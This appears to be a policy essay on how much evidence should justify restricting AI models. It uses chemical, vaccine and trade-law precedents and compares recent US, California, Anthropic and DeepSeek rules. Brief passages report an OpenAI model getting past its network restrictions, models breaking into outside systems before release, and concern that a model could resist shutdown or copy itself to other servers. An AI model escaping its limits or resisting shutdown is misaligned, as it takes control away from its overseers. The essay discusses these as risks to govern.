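Saccharin is the closest parallel to an unvalidated AI indicator. Researchers found that it caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label, treating the rat tumours as an indicator of cancer in people. The indicator was accurate for rats but lacked external validity. Scientists now generally agree that saccharin does not have the same effect in humans, because it causes the tumours through a mechanism that seems peculiar to rats.

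Hansen and Tickner still defend the label, since nobody in 1977 could have known about the mechanism. The restriction was also mild, because people who wanted saccharin could still buy it. A ban would have been harder to defend on the same evidence. Hansen and Tickner think saccharin's existence had discouraged companies from developing more expensive sweeteners, so a warning may have encouraged some useful competition.

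The swine flu case has enough figures to test the rule. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and experts believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths.

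The vaccination programme cost about $125 million, and lawsuits cost roughly another $100 million. The flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the country $7 billion, and that of 1968 $3.9 billion. If we ignore inflation and assume that vaccination would have averted half the loss, the programme was worth its $225 million as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 6% for one like 1957 or 12% for one like 1968. Officials had reason to think the chance was higher, so by this calculation the programme was a reasonable bet, although it turned out to be unnecessary and killed people.

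It may have been better to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, as one member of the advisory committee suggested. That would have avoided the side effects and most of the lawsuits. Other officials worried that distribution would take too long. Their worry had some basis, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began. The committee never properly discussed the proposal.

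Food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects in food, most resembles a withheld AI system. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated bacon after reviewers found problems in animals that had eaten irradiated food. They gave no new approvals until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers. Irradiating 10% of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year, by one estimate. The loss from withholding approval was probably smaller, because better hygiene can prevent many of the same illnesses. Opus 4.8 similarly reduced the loss to people whom Fable 5 turned away.

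Hansen and Tickner argue that regulators can catch over-regulation quickly, so its effects may be short-lived. People recognised swine flu as a false alarm within a year, but irradiation waited well over a decade. Errors probably last longer when a regulator withholds a product, because it stays withheld until someone makes the case for it, whereas a flu season ends on its own.

A regulator can also limit the harm a substance does without giving up its benefits. In the late 1970s scientists found that nitrites in cured meat could form substances that cause cancer, but nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. American officials required lower levels of nitrites and the addition of vitamin C or a similar chemical, rather than banning nitrites. Within about a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of the cancer-causing substances.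 Anthropic revised its biology classifier in a similar attempt to keep the protection while reducing its drawbacks.

### Warnings that people ignored

Failing to act on a real threat can cost far more than a false alarm. The 1957 pandemic cost about 31 times as much as the whole 1976 swine flu programme and killed about 70,000 Americans. In 1968 officials realised too late that a new strain had appeared, and about 33,000 died. Vaccination could have prevented only some of those deaths, but preventing even a tenth of the 1957 losses would have paid for three false alarms like the one in 1976.

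Many of the dangers that critics dismissed were also serious. The 28 real risks in Hansen and Tickner's list include asbestos in schools, second-hand smoke, which causes lung cancer, and PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. If governments had accepted the critics' judgement in all 88 cases, they would have avoided four false positives but left people exposed to these hazards.

Most cases in the European Environment Agency's *Lessons from health hazards*, the collection that includes Hansen and Tickner's chapter, are ignored warnings. The editors were looking for such cases, just as the critics were looking for overreactions, so the collection does not show that ignored warnings are more common than false alarms. Neither collection lets us estimate s or f for chemical regulation as a whole.

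Regulators might also ignore too many warnings if they adopt the standard of proof used in science. Scientists usually take more care to avoid asserting an effect that doesn't exist than to avoid missing a real one. Shrader-Frechette, in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, considers this appropriate in pure science, but distinguishes pure science from science that affects people's welfare. A standard that suits a journal article can therefore be too strict for a decision about a chemical or an AI model. The rule gives the same result, since it can favour restriction when p is only a few per cent.

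PFAS, a large group of industrial chemicals that hardly break down, show why the timing of a restriction matters. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) treats them as a failure of American chemicals law, which moved away from precaution and came to rely on formal risk assessment. Toxic chemicals are now in people's bodies all over the world, and on land and in the sea. A ban can stop new contamination but does little about what is already there, so it prevents less harm the longer a regulator waits. A restriction on a downloadable AI model loses most of its effect on the day the developer publishes the weights.

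## How much evidence a restriction should require

Using the decision formula to judge whether a restriction is worthwhile requires an estimate of the probability of harm. When nobody can make that estimate, officials and developers need a default. Researchers disagree about what the default should be and who should produce the missing evidence.

### The case for evidence first

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, which the journal Science published in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should follow scientific evidence and also help to create it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

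1. Rules have costs, and a rule that rests on a mistaken view of the risk can impose those costs without reducing harm.
2. The evidence on many AI risks is thin, and experts disagree about how to read it.
3. Governments can improve the evidence, because they can require or reward testing and disclosure.
4. Policy should therefore follow the best evidence available and produce more of it.

They want developers to test models before release and to disclose more about their safety practices. They also want governments to monitor harm after release and to protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. None of these measures keeps a model from the public.

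The argument depends on what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which shares several authors with the *Science* article, draws on modelling, simulations and historical analysis as well as empirical research. By that standard, a simulated cyberattack is evidence. A legislator who accepted only observed harm would have almost no evidence about AI-assisted pandemics, while one who also accepted simulations and written tests would have a great deal, most of it unvalidated. Two people can therefore both support "evidence-based policy" and disagree about whether a test score justifies withholding a model.

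### What a high standard of proof can miss

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had criticised earlier calls for this approach in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a few months before the Science article came out. They value evidence too, but think that demanding a lot of it before acting can itself delay action that society needs:

1. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and decide how much of it to release.
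2. Researchers can document familiar, easily measured harms sooner than new or diffuse ones.
3. A high standard of proof for every risk will therefore lead governments to neglect new and diffuse risks, however serious they are.
4. Industries have exploited this before. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research partly to put off regulation.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" concludes that the first aim of AI regulation should be to uncover evidence. It lists 15 goals, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

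The premise about companies is hard to dispute. OpenAI published no failure rates when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and neither Amazon nor the government published the report that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. The historical premise is weaker because Casper and colleagues picked industries whose critics turned out to be right. Tobacco and fossil fuels show that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but in other cases, such as saccharin, more research showed that the alarm was mistaken.

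Both sides want more testing, disclosure and monitoring, but they differ over how much a government may do before those measures have produced any results. Neither paper specifies how strong the evidence should be before a government withdraws a particular model.

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave society unprepared, or make it too late to reduce the harm. The report describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can set up early-warning systems that trigger certain measures when new evidence of risk appears, or require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model.

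The first of these two remedies, an early-warning system, leaves a model available until someone finds signs of danger, while the second keeps it unavailable until the developer shows that it is safe. The dilemma is also much worse for some harms than for others. A government that waits for better data on chatbot fraud will have it within a year or two, although people will be defrauded in the meantime. With engineered pandemics, it might not get conclusive evidence until one has started.

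### Precaution and the risks it creates

The precautionary principle in environmental law is an older answer to this question. The version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration is mild. It only stops them from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something risky to show that it is safe.

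The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle can't guide anyone, because every option carries risks. If regulators approve drugs slowly, they protect some patients from dangerous drugs but deny others a cure. The principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm, so it would forbid both fast and slow approval. Sunstein says people think it gives clear advice because they notice only some of the risks, usually those that come to mind easily. With AI, a pandemic that a system helped cause is easier to picture than a medicine that was never discovered because the system was restricted.

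His objection applies well to the June 2026 suspension. Officials feared that attackers would use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the suspension also took Mythos 5 away from people who defend American government networks. Applying the strong principle consistently would have meant opposing both leaving the models online and suspending them.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a sensible version of the principle includes a test of consistency. We first decide how much evidence of a catastrophe is enough to justify a precaution, and then check whether the same standard would rule out the precaution itself. Suppose a plausible account of how the catastrophe could happen is enough. Refusing to answer questions about enhancing pathogens passes, because it is hard to think of a plausible way the refusals would cause a pandemic. Suspending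 the best tool for finding software flaws may not pass, since criminals with other tools could exploit a flaw that defenders would otherwise have fixed.

Another reply limits the principle to certain situations. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner defends choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but only if nobody has reliable probabilities, some options could end unacceptably, and people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk. The last condition excludes many AI restrictions, such as withholding a model that speeds up medical research, because many people would lose a lot. Stopping a chatbot from discussing a few pathogens could meet it, because most people would lose little.

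Sunstein objects to considering only the harm that a restriction might prevent, but he accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

### What the cannot-rule-out rule requires

The cannot-rule-out rule, which Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, is a strong form of precaution because it requires the developer to prove that a system isn't dangerous. Critics of a restriction usually want the burden of proof to fall on the people imposing it.

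For example, if the harm would be 100 times as large as the loss a restriction causes, and the restriction would avert half of that harm, restricting the system is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 2%. Testers can seldom give a single figure for that probability, so suppose they give a range.

| Estimated probability of harm | Restrict only on proof of danger | Go by the average | Restrict unless tests exclude the danger |
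|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.1% to 10%, average 1% | Release | Release | Restrict |
| 0.1% to 10%, average 3% | Release | Restrict | Restrict |
| 3% to 10% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

The three rules give different results only when the range includes 2%, as it usually does with an unvalidated indicator.

How likely a harm must be to justify a restriction is a separate question from how sure we must be of that estimate, and people often confuse the two. A government could set a high standard of proof for a fairly small risk, for example by requiring strong evidence that a model has at least a 2% chance of causing a disaster. A lack of proof that a model will cause harm is therefore not necessarily a reason to release it.

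There are strong arguments for the cannot-rule-out rule when the harm is irreversible. If officials have to prove the danger first, the proof may come only after the harm has happened. The developer can also supply evidence more easily, since it has the model, the training records and the staff who know how to test the model's full capabilities. And requiring developers to show that a model is safe before they sell it gives them a reason to pay for good tests, rather than a reason to avoid finding evidence that could stop sales.

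These advantages are smaller when the developer can withdraw the model, or when people can notice the harm and stop it. They also depend on the restriction being reversible in practice. A month's delay is usually reversible, but a company that runs out of money while it waits may never release anything.

The main problem with the rule is that it may be impossible to satisfy. We would need about 150 harmless releases of comparable systems to show from experience that the probability of harm is below 2% (by the statistical rule of three), but the rule forbids those releases until someone has shown that the systems are safe. Tests don't solve this, because they establish only the minimum that a model can do.

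Developers avoided this problem for a while by using easy tests that weaker models failed. Models now do too well on those tests, and developers have not yet found an equally convincing replacement. As a result, the rule applies to every new frontier model, whether or not it is dangerous.

A developer that can't show its model lacks a dangerous capability can still avoid a restriction by showing that the risk is acceptable for another reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. A safety case can rest on inability (the model can't carry out the dangerous task), control (safeguards prevent harm even if it can) or alignment (the model is unlikely to try). When Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rely on inability for their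 biology-capable models, they relied on control instead and released the models with classifiers as safeguards.

That keeps the rule usable, but the same difficulty can arise with the safeguards, because nobody can rule out that an attacker will find a jailbreak. "Acceptable risk" is therefore an essential part of the definition, since a developer can sometimes show that a risk is small but never that it is zero. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, a cannot-rule-out rule gives the developer no standard to meet and lets whoever applies it hold a model back for as long as they like.

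### A legal model for acting on insufficient evidence

International trade law has dealt with a similar problem since 1995. Countries restrict imports of food, plants and animals to keep out pests and diseases, and sometimes to protect their own farmers. The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures is meant to allow restrictions that keep out pests and diseases and prevent those that protect farmers from competition. Article 2.2 bars countries from keeping such a restriction without sufficient scientific evidence, except for provisional measures under Article 5.7.

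In 1999 the organisation's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, divided Article 5.7 into four conditions:

- The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
- The country bases its measure on the "available pertinent information".
- It seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
- It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

A country must meet the first two conditions to adopt the measure and the others to keep it. If it fails any one of them, it loses the exemption.

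In the 1999 case, the United States challenged Japan's rules on imported fruit. To keep out a pest called the codling moth, Japan required exporters to fumigate certain fruits and prove that the treatment worked on each variety, even if it already worked on other varieties of the same fruit. Japan lost partly because the information it had collected did not address the central question of whether a fruit's variety affects how well the treatment works. The Appellate Body held that a "reasonable" time depends on the case, including how hard the missing information is to get. Japan's missing information was fairly easy to get, and Japan had taken too long.

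Japan lost again in 2003. It had restricted American apples, with measures such as orchard inspections and buffer zones, to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple trees. This time it failed the first condition, because scientists had long studied fire blight and their work suggested that ripe, healthy apples were very unlikely to spread it. The Appellate Body distinguished insufficient evidence from uncertainty, some of which always remains. Article 5.7 applies only if the evidence does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk.

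A government can also find that evidence is no longer sufficient. The European Union had banned meat from cattle treated with certain hormones and called the ban on five of them provisional. A panel decided that the EU would need a "critical mass" of new evidence to reopen a question that scientists had already assessed. In 2008 the Appellate Body rejected this standard as too strict, because new findings can cast doubt on an assessment without overturning it. It added that a lack of sufficient evidence is meant to be temporary. The country must do its best to get the missing evidence, although it need not guarantee that the research will succeed.

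A regulator can also break trade rules by delaying a decision. Between 1999 and 2003 the EU in effect stopped approving genetically modified crops, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that this had caused undue delay in its approval process. The panel didn't decide whether the crops were safe. It accepted that officials may be cautious, but the EU still had to reach decisions. It could have approved a crop, refused it or adopted a provisional measure.

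This carries over to AI fairly well. A regulator that wanted to restrict a model under a similar rule would have to write down which evidence was missing, arrange for someone to look for it, and set a date to reconsider. The fruit case shows why the research has to address the right question. If the doubt is about whether beginners can carry out the laboratory work, another set of multiple-choice biology questions would not resolve it. The hormone case is relevant because a new model can make last year's trial out of date. Under the apple case, being unable to rule out harm would not be enough by itself to justify a restriction.

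OpenAI came close to this approach with GPT-2 in 2019, though no law required it to. It restricted the model on weak evidence, gave partners access for research, and reconsidered the restriction at each stage. The directive against Fable 5 was much further from this approach. According to Anthropic, the directive contained no specific details of the threat, and it ended when the company and the government reached an agreement.

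Article 5.7 has weaknesses that an AI law would have to fix. It has no rule for what happens if the evidence is still insufficient at the review, which is likely for rare harms. A legislature could let the restriction lapse at that point unless the harm would be irreversible, in which case officials would have to renew it publicly with new reasons. Trade disputes are also slow. The apple case took more than a year and a half from complaint to final ruling, by which time a frontier AI model would be several generations old.

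### Rules and proposals for AI

The table compares five actual or proposed approaches to restricting AI. Only the American framework and DeepSeek's policy are in use.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Standard of proof | Who decides | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US finding on open weights, July 2024 (now history) | Enough added risk from publishing weights | "Sufficient" evidence, with no figure | The federal government | No restriction; monitoring to continue | Not needed |
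| US framework, August 2026 | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | Secret | Security agencies, led by the NSA on the threshold | Up to 30 days before wider release | None published, but taking part is voluntary |
| California's proposed emergency shutdowns, November 2026 | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | "Credible" or "compelling" evidence, depending on the account | State officials | Until the imminent danger passes | To a court, after the order takes effect |
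| Anthropic's proposed court orders, October 2026 | Near-term risk of catastrophic harm | "Serious risk", with no figure | A court, at the attorney general's request | For the court to set | Through the courts |
| DeepSeek's policy, December 2026 | A model more dangerous than the world's best systems in some area | The company's own judgement | DeepSeek | Until it finds a sufficient safety margin | None known |

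In a 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the Commerce Department whether the government should restrict AI models whose weights anyone can download. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against indicators of risk and be ready to act.

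This plan put the evidence-first position into practice. It resembles Article 5.7 with the default reversed, since the government would provisionally allow open weights while it looked for better evidence. That was easier to defend in 2024, when the models were much weaker, than it would be now. But developers can't take back weights once they publish them, so permission to release them isn't really provisional. The plan also needed someone to keep collecting evidence, and the order that had prompted the plan lasted only another six months.

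President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to submit advanced models for review. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that agencies would use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then gets access for up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days.

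The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic's models offline, so other companies may have doubted how voluntary the review would be. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that developers probably take part because resisting would be worse for them. Conner (2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system in the title of an October article in *The Many Open Questions*, a series of objections to the framework.

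The White House finished the framework by early August and kept it confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say the company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but objects to the secrecy, and she has a good precedent. For decades, American export rules publicly specified the encryption key length that made a product subject to control, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by publishing the level of ability that triggers a review and keeping the test questions secret.

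If a threshold is published, a developer could adjust a model to score just below it. But if the threshold stays secret, developers can't tell whether the review applies to them, and outsiders can't check whether the test predicts harm. The NSA may be better placed than anyone to validate a cyber test, since it knows about attacks that never become public. It could record each model's score and later compare the scores with the attacks it sees. If it does this in secret, though, the public won't be able to check the result.

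The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three unnamed sources, that the framework covers closed models and exempts open ones. If so, this is another gap, because open models cannot be recalled after release, whereas a company can withdraw a closed one. Officials may think that open models are too far behind to matter, but the exemption would need to change as soon as that stopped being true. The same sources said that a company's own staff have only limited use of a new model during the 30 days, which is a useful precaution because models have broken into outside systems before their release.

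On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Four outside experts advised on them, including Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote the Science article on evidence-based policy. Evidently, someone can support both evidence-based rules and emergency powers.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the proposed shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. California law currently defines a catastrophic risk by a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* gives the standard of proof as "compelling evidence" of an imminent threat, but other accounts say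 "credible" evidence, a standard that would be considerably easier to meet. The legislature will have to word the standard carefully if it turns the proposal into law.

The proposal includes much of what Article 5.7 requires. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, which is also one of the conditions in the security specialists' open letter about Fable 5. They would have to cancel the order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its guidance. A developer could challenge an order and ask a court to suspend it, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

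An emergency power has no effect on a model that is already on other people's computers. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that this limit is acknowledged in the recommendations, which treat a complete shutdown as a last resort. They also call for independent bodies to test regularly whether a developer can stop its model, including whether the model could resist or copy parts of itself to other servers.

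Better information may be more useful than the shutdown power. The state would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and Jefferson Public Radio adds that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. At a state hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a further power, to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. That cap would restrict an indicator about which there is even less evidence than about test scores.

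Anthropic had sent Newsom its own proposal on 15 October. Independent evaluators would report risks to the state's attorney general. If there was a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, the attorney general could ask a court to pause a model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*). OpenAI's recommendations five days later supported shutdown controls but not court orders.

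Anthropic has an obvious interest in this, since officials took two of its models away in an afternoon without having to persuade a judge. Requiring them to persuade one would still be an improvement in such a case, because they would have to put their evidence in writing, the developer could answer it, and someone with no stake in the outcome would decide.

The drawback of relying on a court is delay. When an OpenAI model got past its network restrictions in September, the company took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, and a court would rarely act that fast. California's proposal is therefore suited to a system that is already doing damage and Anthropic's to a planned release, so the state could adopt both.

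A court would also need to know how likely the harm must be. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that anyone who wants a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided, must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. If a model had a 5% chance of causing 1,000 deaths, the expected loss would be 50 lives, but a judge who followed *Winter* might refuse to pause the model because the harm is unlikely. California could avoid this by writing its own test that requires the attorney general to prove that the risk exceeds a stated level. The judge would then need convincing evidence of a 5% risk, rather than evidence that people will probably die.

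The Chinese company DeepSeek used to publish the weights of nearly all its main models. Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA*, citing Reuters, reports that the company has now set several levels of risk, with requirements that get stricter at each level. If a model surpasses the best systems on certain kinds of risk, DeepSeek will not deploy it until the company has found a sufficient safety margin. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

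This is a rule about marginal risk, and it makes sense for a company that follows the leaders, but the comparison may be with the wrong systems. The most capable models mostly run on their developers' servers behind classifiers, so attackers can't freely use everything those models can do. Suppose the best hosted model scores 80 on some measure of danger and DeepSeek's scores 78. This would not trigger DeepSeek's policy, although publishing the weights could give everyone an ability that had been available only behind safeguards. A better comparison would be with the most dangerous model that attackers can already use without restriction.

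### Twelve companies' promises

Most restrictions so far have come from developers acting under their own policies, so the wording of those policies matters as much as any law. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

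Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 51%.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 28% |

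Governance is the easiest area to improve because companies can copy other industries and each other, but few have. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to a chief risk officer. Companies can't fix their risk analysis by copying, because even the best practices combined score only 28%. Risk analysis is also where they would have to connect test scores with harm.

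Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. This is a serious gap under the cannot-rule-out rule, because a developer that hasn't defined an acceptable level of risk can't show that it has reached that level. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairs of thresholds. When a measure of danger reaches a certain level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level, and the company pauses if it can't meet that requirement.

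Few companies commit so firmly. Many use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision. METR found that eight of 12 companies set conditions for halting development, but a condition is weaker if meeting it only requires the company to consider halting. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, as DeepSeek now does. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry, because each company's release makes the next one look less dangerous.

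AI companies were bound to score badly in comparison with aviation and nuclear power, which had decades of accidents to learn from. Stelling and colleagues scored the companies on the promises in their documents rather than on what they do, and acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. The percentage scores are also an unvalidated indicator, because nobody appears to have shown that companies with higher scores release safer models.

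The wording of a company's framework has legal consequences. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promised to stop when a test reaches a certain score has clearly broken its promise if it continues, but it would be much harder to fine a company that promised only to consider stopping.
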